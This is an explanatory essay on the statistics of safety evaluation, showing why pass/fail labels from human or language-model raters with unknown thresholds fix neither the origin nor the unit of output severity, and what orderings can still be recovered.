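# Recovering absolute severity from pass/fail judgments when rater thresholds are unknown

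## Severity, thresholds and the pass/fail judgment

Safety evaluations of language models commonly end in a set of pass/fail labels. Raters, who may be people or other language models, read a model's outputs and mark each one "pass" or "fail". A "fail" is also called a flag, and the share of outputs flagged is the flag rate. Harm comes in degrees, but raters have only two labels. The usual account is that a rater compares the output's severity, meaning how harmful it is, with a private cut-off called a threshold. The label shows which side of the threshold the output fell on, but not how far from the threshold it was or where the threshold lay. Whether an analyst can recover the outputs' severity from many such labels is a measurement problem, closely related to problems in psychometrics (the statistics of tests and ratings) and signal processing.

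Suppose two teams each collect 1,000 outputs from their own model, and both report that raters flagged 5% of them. Each output has a severity from 0 to 100, which neither team can see. Team A's model produces nothing worse than crude jokes, but the team's raters are strict and flag everything above 10. Team B's model sometimes gives usable advice on poisoning a relative, and the team's raters are lenient and flag only outputs above 70. The table gives invented counts for the two models and the flag rate each group of raters would produce on each set.

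| | Outputs below 10 | Outputs from 10 to 70 | Outputs above 70 | Flag rate, strict raters | Flag rate, lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's model | 950 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Team B's model | 400 | 550 | 50 | 60% | 5% |

Each team reports only the cell that its own raters produced, and those two cells are equal.

Gaps of this kind occur in real data. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, built a test set of prompts and responses that annotators sorted into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. Half of the items are benign, and the other four tiers each hold 12.5%. A strict policy that allows only benign items flags 50% of the set, a moderate policy that also allows the "low" tier flags 37.5%, and a loose policy that allows the "moderate" tier as well flags 25%. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a wider spread when they compared raters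 on 1.25 million news comments. By majority vote, crowd raters called 7.6% toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57%. Different thresholds explain only part of this spread, because the language models also react to something other than toxicity.

### The threshold model

Output i has severity θ_i, and rater j has threshold τ_j. Raters perceive severity with random error, and the noise scale σ_j is the typical size of that error for rater j. Rater j perceives the severity of output i as θ_i + σ_j·ε, where ε is a new random number for each judgment. The rater flags the output when this sum exceeds τ_j or, equivalently, when ε > (τ_j − θ_i)/σ_j.

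Let F be the cumulative distribution of ε, so that F(x) is the probability that ε is at most x. If errors in either direction are equally likely, F is symmetric, and the chance that ε exceeds −x equals the chance that it stays below x. The probability of a flag is then

P(rater j flags output i) = F((θ_i − τ_j)/σ_j).

Common choices for F are the normal distribution function and the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If an output has severity 2 and a rater has threshold 3 and noise scale 0.5, the argument of F is (2 − 3)/0.5 = −2. The logistic function then gives 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, so the rater flags the output about 12 times in 100. For a stricter rater with threshold 1 and the same noise scale, the argument is +2, and the rater flags the output about 88 times in 100. When an output's severity equals a rater's threshold, the rater flags it half the time, whatever the noise scale.

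A rater's noise affects how often she flags an output, separately from her strictness. If the rater with threshold 3 had a noise scale of 2, the argument would be −0.5 and the flag probability about 0.38, so she would flag this output three times as often with the same threshold. A plot of flag probability against severity, called the response function, shows both effects. Changing the threshold shifts the curve left or right, while changing the noise scale makes it steeper or flatter. Language models' judgments are also noisy. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label about 60,000 of the comments a second time, 2.4% of its flags changed.

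The model comes from signal-detection theory. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises it, the observer's evidence amounts to a single number, and the observer says that a signal is present if this number is above a threshold. The theory also separates the observer's sensitivity from the placement of the threshold, known as the criterion. Experimenters in a detection experiment can count hits and false alarms because they know which trials contained a signal, but safety evaluators usually have no such answer key.

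*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser version of the threshold model for safety ratings. Each output has a true severity, which each rater perceives through their own function, and the only requirement on the labels is that the chance of a flag never falls as perceived severity rises. The paper assumes no common calibrated scale across raters. In the threshold model, by contrast, all raters perceive the same θ_i and differ only in τ_j and σ_j. The threshold model is a special case of the looser one, so anything that can't be recovered from the labels under the threshold model can't be recovered under the looser one either.

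### Rater "severity" in psychometric papers

Unlike this notation, the psychometric literature uses "severity" for a property of raters, and the sign of that property varies between papers. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fit ratings of hate speech with a many-facet Rasch model, which places comments, survey questions and raters on one scale. A rater with higher severity in their model is less likely to label a comment hateful, so their rater severity corresponds to τ_j, and a "severe" rater is a lenient one. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same family of models to ratings of summaries, but there higher severity means a stricter rater.

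Both papers subtract the rater's term from the log-odds of the higher rating category. A higher category means more hateful text in one paper and better writing in the other, so the rater's term has opposite meanings in the two papers. Both use τ for the step between neighbouring rating categories, not for a rater's threshold.

### One dimension

Treating θ_i as a single number assumes that all harms can be placed on one scale. Mishra and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that it is standard in psychometric models. It is easiest to defend within one kind of harm. For hate speech, for example, Sachdeva and Boudol use a continuum that runs from neutral or supportive speech through disrespect, insult and dehumanisation to calls for genocide.

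The assumption that outputs have positions on one line of severity can fail across kinds of harm. Compare a tirade of ethnic slurs with no practical information to a courteous, workable set of instructions for making a nerve agent. A rater who cares most about contempt for people flags the tirade and passes the instructions. Another, who cares most about physical danger, does the reverse. If both outputs were on one line, the first rater's labels would place the tirade above her threshold and the instructions at or below it, making the tirade more severe. The second rater's labels would imply the opposite order. Random error could produce this disagreement once, but it could not make the first rater flag the tirade more often over many repetitions while the second flags the instructions more often, because F rises with severity for every rater.

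A practical response is to measure each kind of harm separately. Ding and colleagues wrote separate tier descriptions for seven categories of risk, and Mishra and colleagues note that their method can be applied to one dimension at a time if raters also score that way. However, separate scales don't show how a "high" on one compares with a "high" on another.

Judgments within a single category can depend on more than one dimension. Yue and Vance looked at comments that crowd raters consider non-toxic. Haiku flags 51% of these comments when they contain "you" at least four times, compared with 12% when the word is absent. For a single crowd rater, the share rises only from 6% to 10%. Haiku called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but passed it when "they" replaced "you". A low threshold alone would not produce this pattern. When Yue and Vance set the cut-offs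 of seven language models so that each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, every model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none.

The evidence on human raters is harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues analysed ratings of AI-generated images in which crowd raters scored each image from 0 to 4 and trained raters, following guidelines, marked it safe or unsafe. A one-point increase in score predicted an unsafe label less strongly for Latinx and East Asian crowd raters than for other groups, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well. Mishra and colleagues conclude that these groups order small differences in severity differently. Uneven use of the five scores would also weaken the link between score and label, so the result does not show whether the groups perceive severity differently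 or report it differently.

### What "absolute" severity can mean

People who ask for an output's absolute severity may want different things, and each requires a different kind of extra information.

An insurer or a regulator weighing costs needs severity in units of actual harm, such as injuries per thousand readers or money lost per victim. Pass/fail labels don't record these harms, so the analyst also needs records or experiments that link each kind of output to what happened afterwards.

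A company with written rules may need to know where an output lies relative to a fixed policy line. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal criterion as an expert adjudication of whether a response violates the stated policy. The judge used in an evaluation is a stand-in for that criterion, often a poor one, which is also why they doubt many comparisons of attack success rates (flag rates on adversarial prompts). To locate the judge's threshold relative to the policy line, the analyst needs outputs that experts have adjudicated. The line must also stay fixed, but Ding and colleagues observe that enforcement differs between platforms and changes over time. For example, X permits consensual adult content if users label it, while some Reddit communities restrict it.

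A third use of the word concerns comparability. An evaluator who tests one release in March and another in September needs a severity of 4 to mean the same thing in both months, whatever it means in injuries or under a policy. This requires outputs or raters common to both batches, and some reason to believe they did not change in between. That belief is risky when the raters are language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve models that graded essays and made five comparisons between model versions. Strictness shifted by more than chance would explain in all five, and in one case by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A provider also restricted access to one of the judges during the study.

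### Ordinal and interval scales

Even if labels cannot give an absolute value for severity, they might still give differences in severity, or only an order. The standard vocabulary for these distinctions comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* cites the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, although equal steps in the numbers do not represent equal differences in hardness.

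An interval scale also makes differences comparable, but its zero point (origin) and step size (unit) are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30.

The distinction decides which summaries of a model's outputs make sense. Let one model produce three outputs with severities 1, 1 and 7, and another produce three outputs of severity 2. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2. If the scale is only ordinal, an analyst may just as well write 3 in place of 7, and the first model's mean drops to 1.67, below the second's. The medians, 1 and 2, keep their order under any such relabelling. A statement about average severity therefore needs at least an interval scale. A count of injuries goes further still, because it has a true zero. (Measurement theorists reserve the term "absolute scale" for counts and probabilities, a narrower usage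 than any of the meanings above.)

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable when the probabilities of the observable data determine it uniquely, so unlimited data would reveal its true value. If two values give the same probabilities, no amount of data can distinguish them.

Imprecision is a separate problem, and more labels reduce it. If the rater who flags an output with probability 0.12 could judge it independently 100 times, the observed share of flags would have a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 0.03. With 10,000 judgments, the standard error would fall to about 0.003.

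If the rater judged the output infinitely many times, the analyst would learn the exact flag probability. If he also knew that F was logistic, he could solve for (θ_i − τ_j)/σ_j and obtain −2. This ratio, the signed distance from threshold to output in units of the rater's noise, is identifiable, but the severity, threshold and noise scale are not separately identifiable. With a noise scale of 0.5, a severity of 2 and a threshold of 3 give −2, and so do a severity of 12 and a threshold of 13. More outputs and raters would not resolve this ambiguity, because adding 10 to every severity and every threshold leaves all the flag probabilities unchanged.

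Error bars don't reveal this problem because they reflect only sampling variation. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction between reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement. If the two teams with 5% flag rates had each collected a million outputs, they would have known those rates to within a few hundredths of a percentage point but still wouldn't have known their raters' thresholds.

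## Why the labels fix neither origin nor unit

Adding 10 to every severity and threshold is one of infinitely many changes that leave the flag probabilities as they were. To get the whole family, choose any positive number a and any number b. Replace each severity θ_i with aθ_i + b, each threshold τ_j with aτ_j + b, and each noise scale σ_j with aσ_j. The argument of the response function becomes

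((aθ_i + b) − (aτ_j + b))/(aσ_j) = a(θ_i − τ_j)/(aσ_j) = (θ_i − τ_j)/σ_j.

The b's cancel in the subtraction and the a's cancel in the division, so every rater flags each output exactly as often as before. Changing b moves the origin of the severity scale and changing a alters its unit, so the labels fix neither.

The result also holds for each individual judgment, not just for probabilities. Rater j flags output i when θ_i + σ_j·ε > τ_j. For any a > 0, multiplying both sides by a and adding b gives aθ_i + b + aσ_j·ε > aτ_j + b, which is true in exactly the same cases. The result therefore doesn't depend on the shape of F, on whether errors are independent, or on which raters saw which outputs.

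A study with 500 outputs and 20 raters has 540 unknowns: 500 severities, 20 thresholds and 20 noise scales. The labels can determine at most 538 independent combinations of them. Adding another 500 outputs would raise both numbers by 500, so the shortfall would still be two.

### Shift, rescaling and distortion

When a = 1, every severity and threshold moves by the same amount, which is a shift. When a ≠ 1, the scale also stretches or compresses, which is a rescaling. More generally, the analyst can apply any increasing function g to all severities and thresholds, stretching some parts of the scale more than others. This is a distortion, and it is easiest to see when raters make no errors. A rater then flags an output exactly when θ > τ, which is equivalent to g(θ) > g(τ) because g is increasing.

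The following table gives two versions of the same four outputs. The three raters' thresholds are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 in version 1, and 1.5, 2.5 and 50 in version 2.

| Output | Severity, version 1 | Severity, version 2 | Strict rater | Middle rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| B | 2 | 2 | flag | pass | pass |
| C | 3 | 3 | flag | flag | pass |
| D | 4 | 100 | flag | flag | flag |

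All twelve labels are the same in both versions, but mean severity is 2.5 in version 1 and 26.5 in version 2. Output D may be slightly or vastly worse than C, because the lenient rater's threshold lies somewhere between them and her labels don't show how wide the gap is. The order of the outputs is the same in both versions.

Now let the raters make errors. Suppose three outputs have severities 0, 1 and 2, two raters have thresholds 0 and 1, and both noise scales are 1. Multiplying everything by 10 gives severities 0, 10 and 20, thresholds 0 and 10, and noise scales of 10. With a logistic F, both versions produce these flag probabilities:

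| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater (threshold 0 in both versions) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Lenient rater (threshold 1 or 10) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

With random error in the judgments, the analyst can't stretch only the top of the scale. If output 3 had severity 3 instead of 2, with the noise scale still at 1, the strict rater would flag it with probability 0.95, and the analyst could detect the difference with enough repeated judgments. Random error makes the frequency of flags depend on the distance between an output's severity and the rater's threshold, which error-free labels don't reveal.

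That information depends on the assumption that errors are equally large all along the scale. A rater flags when θ + σε > τ, which is equivalent to g(θ + σε) > g(τ) for any increasing function g. If g(x) = 10^x, the three severities become 1, 10 and 100, the thresholds become 1 and 10, and a rater's error multiplies severity by a random factor instead of adding a random amount. The flag probabilities in the table stay the same, but mean severity is 37 instead of 1. The labels can't show whether raters misjudge harm by some number of points or by some percentage. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) makes the same point about consumers, whose choices alone can't distinguish a utility function from any increasing function of it.

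Psychometricians face this ambiguity when they leave the response functions unspecified. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (He, 2023) considers people of unknown ability who answer test questions. The people correspond to outputs and the questions to raters. Any increasing transformation of ability, with the response functions adjusted to match, gives the same distribution of answers. The paper therefore sets the distribution of ability by convention to be uniform between 0 and 1, and shows how to convert the model to a normal distribution.

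For harmful outputs, this choice of scale determines how far the worst ones are from the rest. The step from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile of severity is as long as the step from the 50th to the 50.9th on the uniform scale, but about 34 times as long on the normal scale.

The next table lists which ambiguities remain under progressively stronger assumptions.

| What the analyst assumes | Shift | Rescaling | Distortion |
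|---|---|---|---|
| Only that raters flag more often as severity rises | remains | remains | remains |
| Additive form: equally noisy raters, whose flag probability depends on θ − τ through an unknown curve | remains | remains | removed, given enough variety of outputs and thresholds |
| Known F, unknown noise scales | remains | remains | removed |
| Known F, equal noise of known size | remains | removed | removed |

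The flag probabilities above show how the additive form works even if the curve is unknown. The strict rater flags output 1 with the same probability, 0.50, as the lenient rater flags output 2. Output 1 must then lie as far from the strict threshold as output 2 does from the lenient one, so the gap between the two outputs equals the gap between the two thresholds. By the same reasoning, the matching probabilities of 0.73 show that outputs 2 and 3 are also separated by this gap, so output 2 lies halfway between outputs 1 and 3.

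If F is known, even a single noisy rater's probability of flagging an output gives that output's distance from her threshold in units of her noise. To convert these distances into points on a severity scale, the analyst needs to know the size of the rater's noise in points. Knowing that all raters are equally noisy doesn't help unless he also knows how noisy they are.

The shift remains in every row because all the response functions depend on severity only relative to a threshold. The analyst needs an anchor to remove it.

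### Collecting more raters

A larger and more varied pool of raters would not show which version is correct. Suppose the team in the error-free example adds a rater who passes outputs A, B and C and flags D. A threshold of 3.7 in version 1 or 70 in version 2 would produce these labels. Every possible threshold in version 1 has a counterpart in version 2 that produces the same labels, so both versions would still fit the data however many raters the team added. More raters could, however, help to order outputs that the first three didn't separate.

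Averaging over raters doesn't fix the origin either. It cancels individual raters' differences from the pool's typical threshold, but that threshold is unknown. The same problem arises even with continuous ratings. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024) model each rating as a true score plus the rater's bias plus random error. Adding a point to every true score and subtracting one from every bias leaves the ratings unchanged, so they set the mean bias to zero. Under this convention, a pool of equally lenient raters looks unbiased.

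More raters can even add ambiguities if they judge separate material. Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*, a manual page for the rating-analysis program Facets, covers data that split into unconnected groups. Each group can move along the scale independently, so infinitely many sets of estimates fit equally well. This happens when two teams each evaluate their own model with their own raters. According to the manual, raw scores avoid the problem only by treating all judges as equally strict. People who compare the two teams' flag rates directly make the same assumption.

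### Normalisation in probit and logit models

Economists met the same problem in studying yes/no decisions, such as whether a shopper buys a product. Their data record the decision but not how much she wanted the product. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (2013) notes that a hidden quantity is at least zero exactly when any positive multiple of it is, so the decisions don't determine its scale.

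Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, works through the probit model, which assumes normal errors. Suppose a shopper with income x buys when β₁ + β₂x is at least as large as a random cut-off with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Writing Φ for the normal distribution function, the probability that she buys is

Φ((β₁ − μ)/σ + (β₂/σ)x).

Even unlimited data on shoppers with different incomes would determine only the two ratios (β₁ − μ)/σ and β₂/σ, which contain four unknowns. If the ratios are 1 and 2, then (β₁, β₂, μ, σ) could be (1, 2, 0, 1) or (7, 8, 3, 4).

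The usual solution is to set μ = 0 and σ = 1, which leaves one value for each coefficient. Economists call such a restriction a normalisation, and other normalisations would work equally well. Lewbel notes that one could fix the intercept at zero and the length of the slope vector at one, and leave the mean and variance of the errors free. *Nonparametric Identification in Index Models of Link Formation* (2017) instead sets one quantile of the error to zero and the distance between two quantiles to one, which works even for distributions with infinite variance. It adds that readers should recognise the "fundamental arbitrariness" of the choice.

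By convention, the logit model uses the standard logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.81. Its slopes are therefore usually about 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as probit slopes from the same data, although the predicted probabilities are nearly the same. Lewbel advises economists to convert estimates to one normalisation before comparing them, or to compare quantities that don't depend on the normalisation.

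When the distribution of the errors is unknown and may vary with x, requiring them to average zero at every x has no identifying power. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Maximum Score Problem* (2024) cites this result from Charles Manski's *Identification of Binary Response Models* (1988). A tiny chance of an enormous error can bring the average back to zero while hardly changing how often a rater flags an output. Requiring a median of zero is more informative, because a rater then flags an output more than half the time exactly when it lies above her threshold. Her flag rate therefore shows which side of the threshold the output is on, but not how far away it is.

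A normalisation is a very weak assumption. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, groups together all parameter values that are equivalent under a given model and treats a normalisation as picking one member to represent each group. Gao proves that this cannot narrow the range of values the data allow for any quantity. The data can identify a quantity only if it has the same value throughout the group. Flag probabilities meet this condition, as does the ratio of one severity gap to another in the noisy additive model. Mean severity does not, because a and b both change it. If an analyst sets σ = 1 and reports a mean severity of 2.3, that number depends on the analyst's choice of scale.

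Percentage changes are especially misleading because they depend on the zero point. In Gao's example, the temperature rises from 1 to 11 degrees Celsius across two days. That is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin. If a model's mean severity falls from 5 to 3, a developer could announce a 40% improvement. Moving the origin by 10 fits the labels equally well, but turns the same change into a fall from 15 to 13, or 13%.

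Some restrictions that look like normalisations are substantive assumptions. Setting one rater's noise scale to 1 chooses a unit, but setting every rater's to 1 also assumes that they are equally noisy. If F is known, the labels can show that this is false, because a noisier rater has a flatter response function. Freyberger therefore counts a restriction as a normalisation, relative to a quantity of interest, only if imposing it leaves the possible values of that quantity unchanged.

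His own case is research on how children acquire skills, where economists commonly fix the unit of skill by convention. He shows that one popular equation for skill growth already determines the unit, so the convention conflicts with the model and biases the estimates. Recording a skill measure in months instead of years can then change the recommended timing of investment in a child.

An evaluator can make a similar mistake when comparing two releases judged by separate groups of raters. If he set mean severity to 0 and its variance to 1 for the March outputs, then did the same for September, the two releases would have the same mean severity because he set both to 0. Normalising March alone wouldn't settle the comparison either. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) shows this for groups of people answering a questionnaire whose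 items may work differently in each group. Fixing one group's mean and variance sets that group's scale, but differences in how the items work can absorb a shift or rescaling of any other group.

Not every choice of scale is arbitrary. Lewbel describes surveys that ask people whether they would pay more than a stated price. The price is a known threshold in dollars, so the researcher can use the answers to recover willingness to pay in dollars. Setting the error variance to 1 and ignoring the prices' unit would discard this information.

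### Adding a Bayesian prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what he believes about the unknowns before seeing the labels. Combining it with the labels produces a posterior, which gives a severity and an error bar for every output, but the origin and unit of those severities come from the prior. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025) observes that Bayesian item response models typically fix the scale with a constraining prior, while other versions confine the hidden values to a set range or assign chosen values to some of them.

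To see what the prior contributes, suppose every noise scale is known to be 1, so that only the shift is unknown. Let d stand for all the differences between severities and thresholds, and b for the overall position of the scale. The labels depend only on d, so their likelihood L contains no b. Bayes' rule gives

posterior(d, b) ∝ L(d) × prior(d) × prior(b given d).

Dividing by the posterior for d gives posterior(b given d) = prior(b given d). The analyst can learn about d from the labels, but for any given value of d, they don't change his beliefs about b.

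Suppose unlimited labels from one rater on one output have established that θ − τ = −2, where θ is the output's severity and τ is the rater's threshold. One analyst gives θ and τ independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gets a posterior for θ with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.71. A second analyst centres both priors on 10 and gets a posterior with mean 9 and the same standard deviation. Both predict the same flags, so no further label could favour one analyst's estimate over the other's. The labels reduce each analyst's standard deviation for the severity from 1 to 0.71 because they fix its distance from the threshold. But they don't reduce uncertainty about the midpoint between severity and threshold, which has a standard deviation of 0.71 both before and after labelling.

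More data can make the error bars seriously misleading. Suppose there are 900 outputs and 100 raters, and the labels have established all the differences among their severities and thresholds. If the first analyst again gives every severity and threshold an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, his posterior standard deviation for each severity is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. This precision comes from his assumption that the 1,000 severities and thresholds scatter independently around 0, which forces their average to be close to 0. The second analyst, who centres everything on 10, gets equally narrow error bars around severities 10 points higher. If both analysts had treated the centre as unknown, with a prior standard deviation of 5, the posterior standard deviation for each severity would have been about 5.

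The same thing happens to the unit if the noise scales are unknown and the prior places them near 1. Gao warns more generally that a prior added after a normalisation can be a substantive restriction. For instance, an evaluator may set mean severity to 0 by convention and then add a prior that few outputs exceed 5. That prior has content only if 5 means something on a scale whose origin he chose himself.

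A prior can legitimately fix the origin if it carries information from outside the labels. Suppose experts have compared a rater's threshold with outputs of known severity and placed it at 3, give or take 0.5. An output two points below her threshold then has a severity of about 1, with the same margin, if the analyst knows little else about it. More labels from the same rater won't reduce that margin, but a better estimate of her threshold will.

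## What survives: the order of outputs

In the error-free example with outputs A to D, both versions of the severities put the outputs in the same order. An analyst who knows neither the severities nor the thresholds can find that order by counting flags, because A gets none, B one, C two and D three.

Only four of the eight combinations of three pass/fail labels can occur here, because an output above one rater's threshold is also above every lower threshold. An output that the lenient rater flags, for example, gets three flags. In general, J error-free raters cut the severity line at J points, so their labels sort the outputs into at most J + 1 classes. Psychometricians call data with this structure a Guttman scale.

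In *Mokken Scale Analysis*, Van Schuur (2003) describes an invented survey of 100 people and six political activities, from voting for sheriff to running for office. Only seven of the 64 possible answer patterns occur, because everyone who takes part in a rarer activity also takes part in all the more common ones. In a safety evaluation, the people correspond to outputs and the activities to raters. A rare activity corresponds to a lenient rater, who seldom flags outputs.

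Standard statistical tools can give misleading results on such data. Van Schuur's principal component analysis of the survey splits the six activities into two groups, three common and three rare, although all six lie on one line by construction. An evaluator who analysed flags this way could conclude that strict and lenient raters were responding to two kinds of harm.

The classes are also coarse. Five raters can sort 1,000 outputs into at most six classes, so at least one class must contain 167 or more outputs that the labels don't separate.

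### The tie at the top

The most serious ties are among the outputs that every rater flags, because all outputs above the most lenient threshold get the same labels regardless of severity. If that threshold lies just below usable advice on poisoning one person, a workable plan for poisoning a city's water supply gets no more flags than that advice. In the test set of Ding and colleagues, even the most lenient of the three policies flags both of the two most severe tiers.

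Random error breaks this tie only in theory. Suppose the most lenient of ten raters has threshold 5 and noise scale 1, with logistic errors. She passes an output of severity 10 about once in 150 judgments and an output of severity 15 about once in 22,000. If the other nine raters are equally noisy and each rater labels each output once, all ten will very probably flag both outputs.

The evaluator needs a rater with a higher threshold rather than more raters of the same kind. This rater would pass the advice on poisoning one person but flag the plan to poison the water supply. Few safety teams would recruit someone that lenient, but a team could instruct a rater to flag only outputs that might cause mass casualties.

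### Ordering outputs when raters make errors

With random error, a lenient rater will sometimes flag an output that a strict rater passes, so the Guttman pattern no longer holds exactly. Robert Mokken developed a model for such data in 1971, called monotone homogeneity. It assumes that all outputs lie on a single severity scale, that the raters' errors on an output are independent, and that each rater's probability of flagging never falls as severity rises. It makes no other assumption about the shape of that relationship.

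If a rater flags A more often than B over many repeated judgments, A must be the more severe output. Usually each rater judges an output only once, so the analyst has to rely on how many raters flag it. *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) explains that the Mokken model justifies ordering outputs by total score, here the number of flags, but doesn't allow an analyst to estimate their positions on the severity scale.

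That order holds only on average. Suppose three raters flag A with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and B with probabilities 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. A gets more flags than B in 54% of cases, B gets more than A in 14%, and they tie in 32%. Adding raters who are more likely to flag A than B by a similar margin makes reversals rarer.

Analysts can use the labels to check whether a response function rises. Van Schuur demonstrates this with a survey in which 1,019 Dutch respondents answered nine questions about religious belief. He groups respondents by how many of eight questions they answered "yes" to, then finds the share of each group that believes in reincarnation, the ninth question. The share climbs from 7% to 98%, then falls to 93% in the group that said yes to all eight. Chance would not easily explain a fall this large, so a researcher might drop the question. With safety labels, the analyst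 would group outputs by how many of the other raters flagged them and check whether the remaining rater's flag rate rises from group to group.

Passing this check doesn't prove that the raters are ordering outputs by severity. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested reacted to second-person words. A panel of such models could agree closely on an order that partly reflected how often "you" appeared in each comment.

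### When raters see different outputs

Comparing two outputs by their number of flags is safe only if the same raters judged both. In the error-free example, the lenient rater passes output C and the strict rater flags output B, although C is more severe. If those were the only two labels, the analyst would wrongly rank B as more severe than C.

Correcting for each rater's strictness would solve this if raters differed only in strictness, but Sijtsma and van der Ark point out that response functions in real data often cross. For example, of the two earlier raters with threshold 3, the one with noise scale 2 flags an output of severity 2 more often than the one with noise scale 0.5, but flags an output of severity 4 less often (62% against 88%). Neither is stricter overall, so no single correction can make their labels comparable.

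When both raters judge every output, crossing curves don't change the order of the outputs, because each curve still rises with severity. When the raters judge different outputs, crossing can reverse the order. For example, the noisier rater flags an output of severity 3.5 in 56% of judgments, while the steadier rater flags a milder output, of severity 3.2, in 60%. Mokken's stricter model, double monotonicity, rules out crossing, so the raters have the same order of strictness at every severity.

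### Random assignment

An evaluator can also recover the order without estimating any rater's strictness by drawing each output's rater at random from the same pool. An output's chance of being flagged is then the average of the pool members' flag probabilities. If each member's probability rises with severity, the average does too, even if the members' probability curves cross.

Suppose 70% of the pool would flag A and 40% would flag B, and the evaluator draws a rater for each output independently. The four possible results have these probabilities:

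| | B flagged | B passed |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| A passed | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The labels differ in 54% of cases, and A is the flagged output in 0.42/0.54, or 78%, of those. One pair of labels is therefore weak evidence about the order. With 100 randomly drawn raters for each output, the share who flag A is expected to be 30 percentage points higher than the share who flag B, with a standard error of about 7 points.

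If one randomly drawn rater judged both outputs without error, the labels would differ in only 30% of cases. In all of those cases the rater would flag A and not B, because anyone whose threshold is below B's severity would also flag A.

The guarantee depends on how the evaluator assigns raters. Moderation teams might reasonably send the most disturbing material to experienced staff. If long exposure has made those staff more lenient, the worst outputs could get fewer flags than milder ones. Even with random assignment, flag rates can't rank two outputs that the whole pool would flag, because both have a flag probability of 1.

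### Numerical scores on incomparable scales

Random assignment can help even when raters give numerical scores and use the scale in very different ways. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) studies reviewers who turn an item's true value into a score through an unknown function, which can be any strictly increasing function. Two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random, and the analyst has to pick the better item.

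If one reviewer always gives higher scores than the other, picking the item with the higher score means picking whichever item that reviewer happened to get, which is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that every deterministic rule has at least one case where it does no better than a coin toss.

Wang and Shah avoid this problem with a randomized rule that picks the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w increases with the gap between the scores, for example w = gap/(1 + gap). Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, one reviewer reports true values, and the other adds a point. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule picks the better item with probability 0.80. If she gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, and the probability is 0.33. The average is 0.57, slightly better than a coin toss. Wang and Shah prove that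 the average exceeds one half for any two distinct values and any increasing functions from true values to scores.

Wang and Shah extend the method to many reviewers by pairing them up and taking a majority vote. Comparing the two items' mean scores, median scores or pairwise wins offers no such guarantee, however many reviewers take part. They present their results as challenging the common view that uncalibrated scores are useful only for their ranking.

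The improvement is small, and the method reduces accuracy when reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation where one reviewer adds a point, the best version makes about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss. If both reviewers report true values, the same version makes about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss, whereas picking the higher score would make none.

Pass/fail labels don't support the same guarantee. A rater gives the same label to all outputs on one side of her threshold, so her response isn't strictly increasing. If no error-free rater's threshold lies between two outputs, every rater labels them alike, and no method can order them better than chance. If a threshold lies between them, random assignment already makes the flagged output more likely to be the worse one. Wang and Shah's method adds nothing in that case, because its advantage comes from the size of the gap between scores,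 and two different labels always differ by the same amount.

### Raters who attend to different harms

The tirade and the nerve-agent instructions can't be ordered on a single scale if some raters care about contempt and others about physical danger. Random assignment of raters still produces a ranking, but it depends on who is in the pool. If 60% of the pool flags only the tirade and 40% flags only the instructions, the tirade ranks higher. Swapping those proportions would reverse the ranking.

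Estimating a separate order for each harm requires more than fitting a model with two dimensions. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, analyse models in which each answer depends on a weighted sum of several hidden traits. Applied to safety labels, a rater's log-odds of flagging might be uC + vD, where C is the output's contempt, D its danger, and u and v the weights that the rater gives them. Now replace C with C + D, and replace v with v − u. The sum doesn't change:

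u(C + D) + (v − u)D = uC + vD.

Suppose the tirade has contempt 4 and danger 0, and the instructions have contempt 0 and danger 4. After the substitution, both score 4 on the first dimension, but the flag probabilities stay the same, so the labels can't determine whether that dimension is contempt alone or contempt plus danger.

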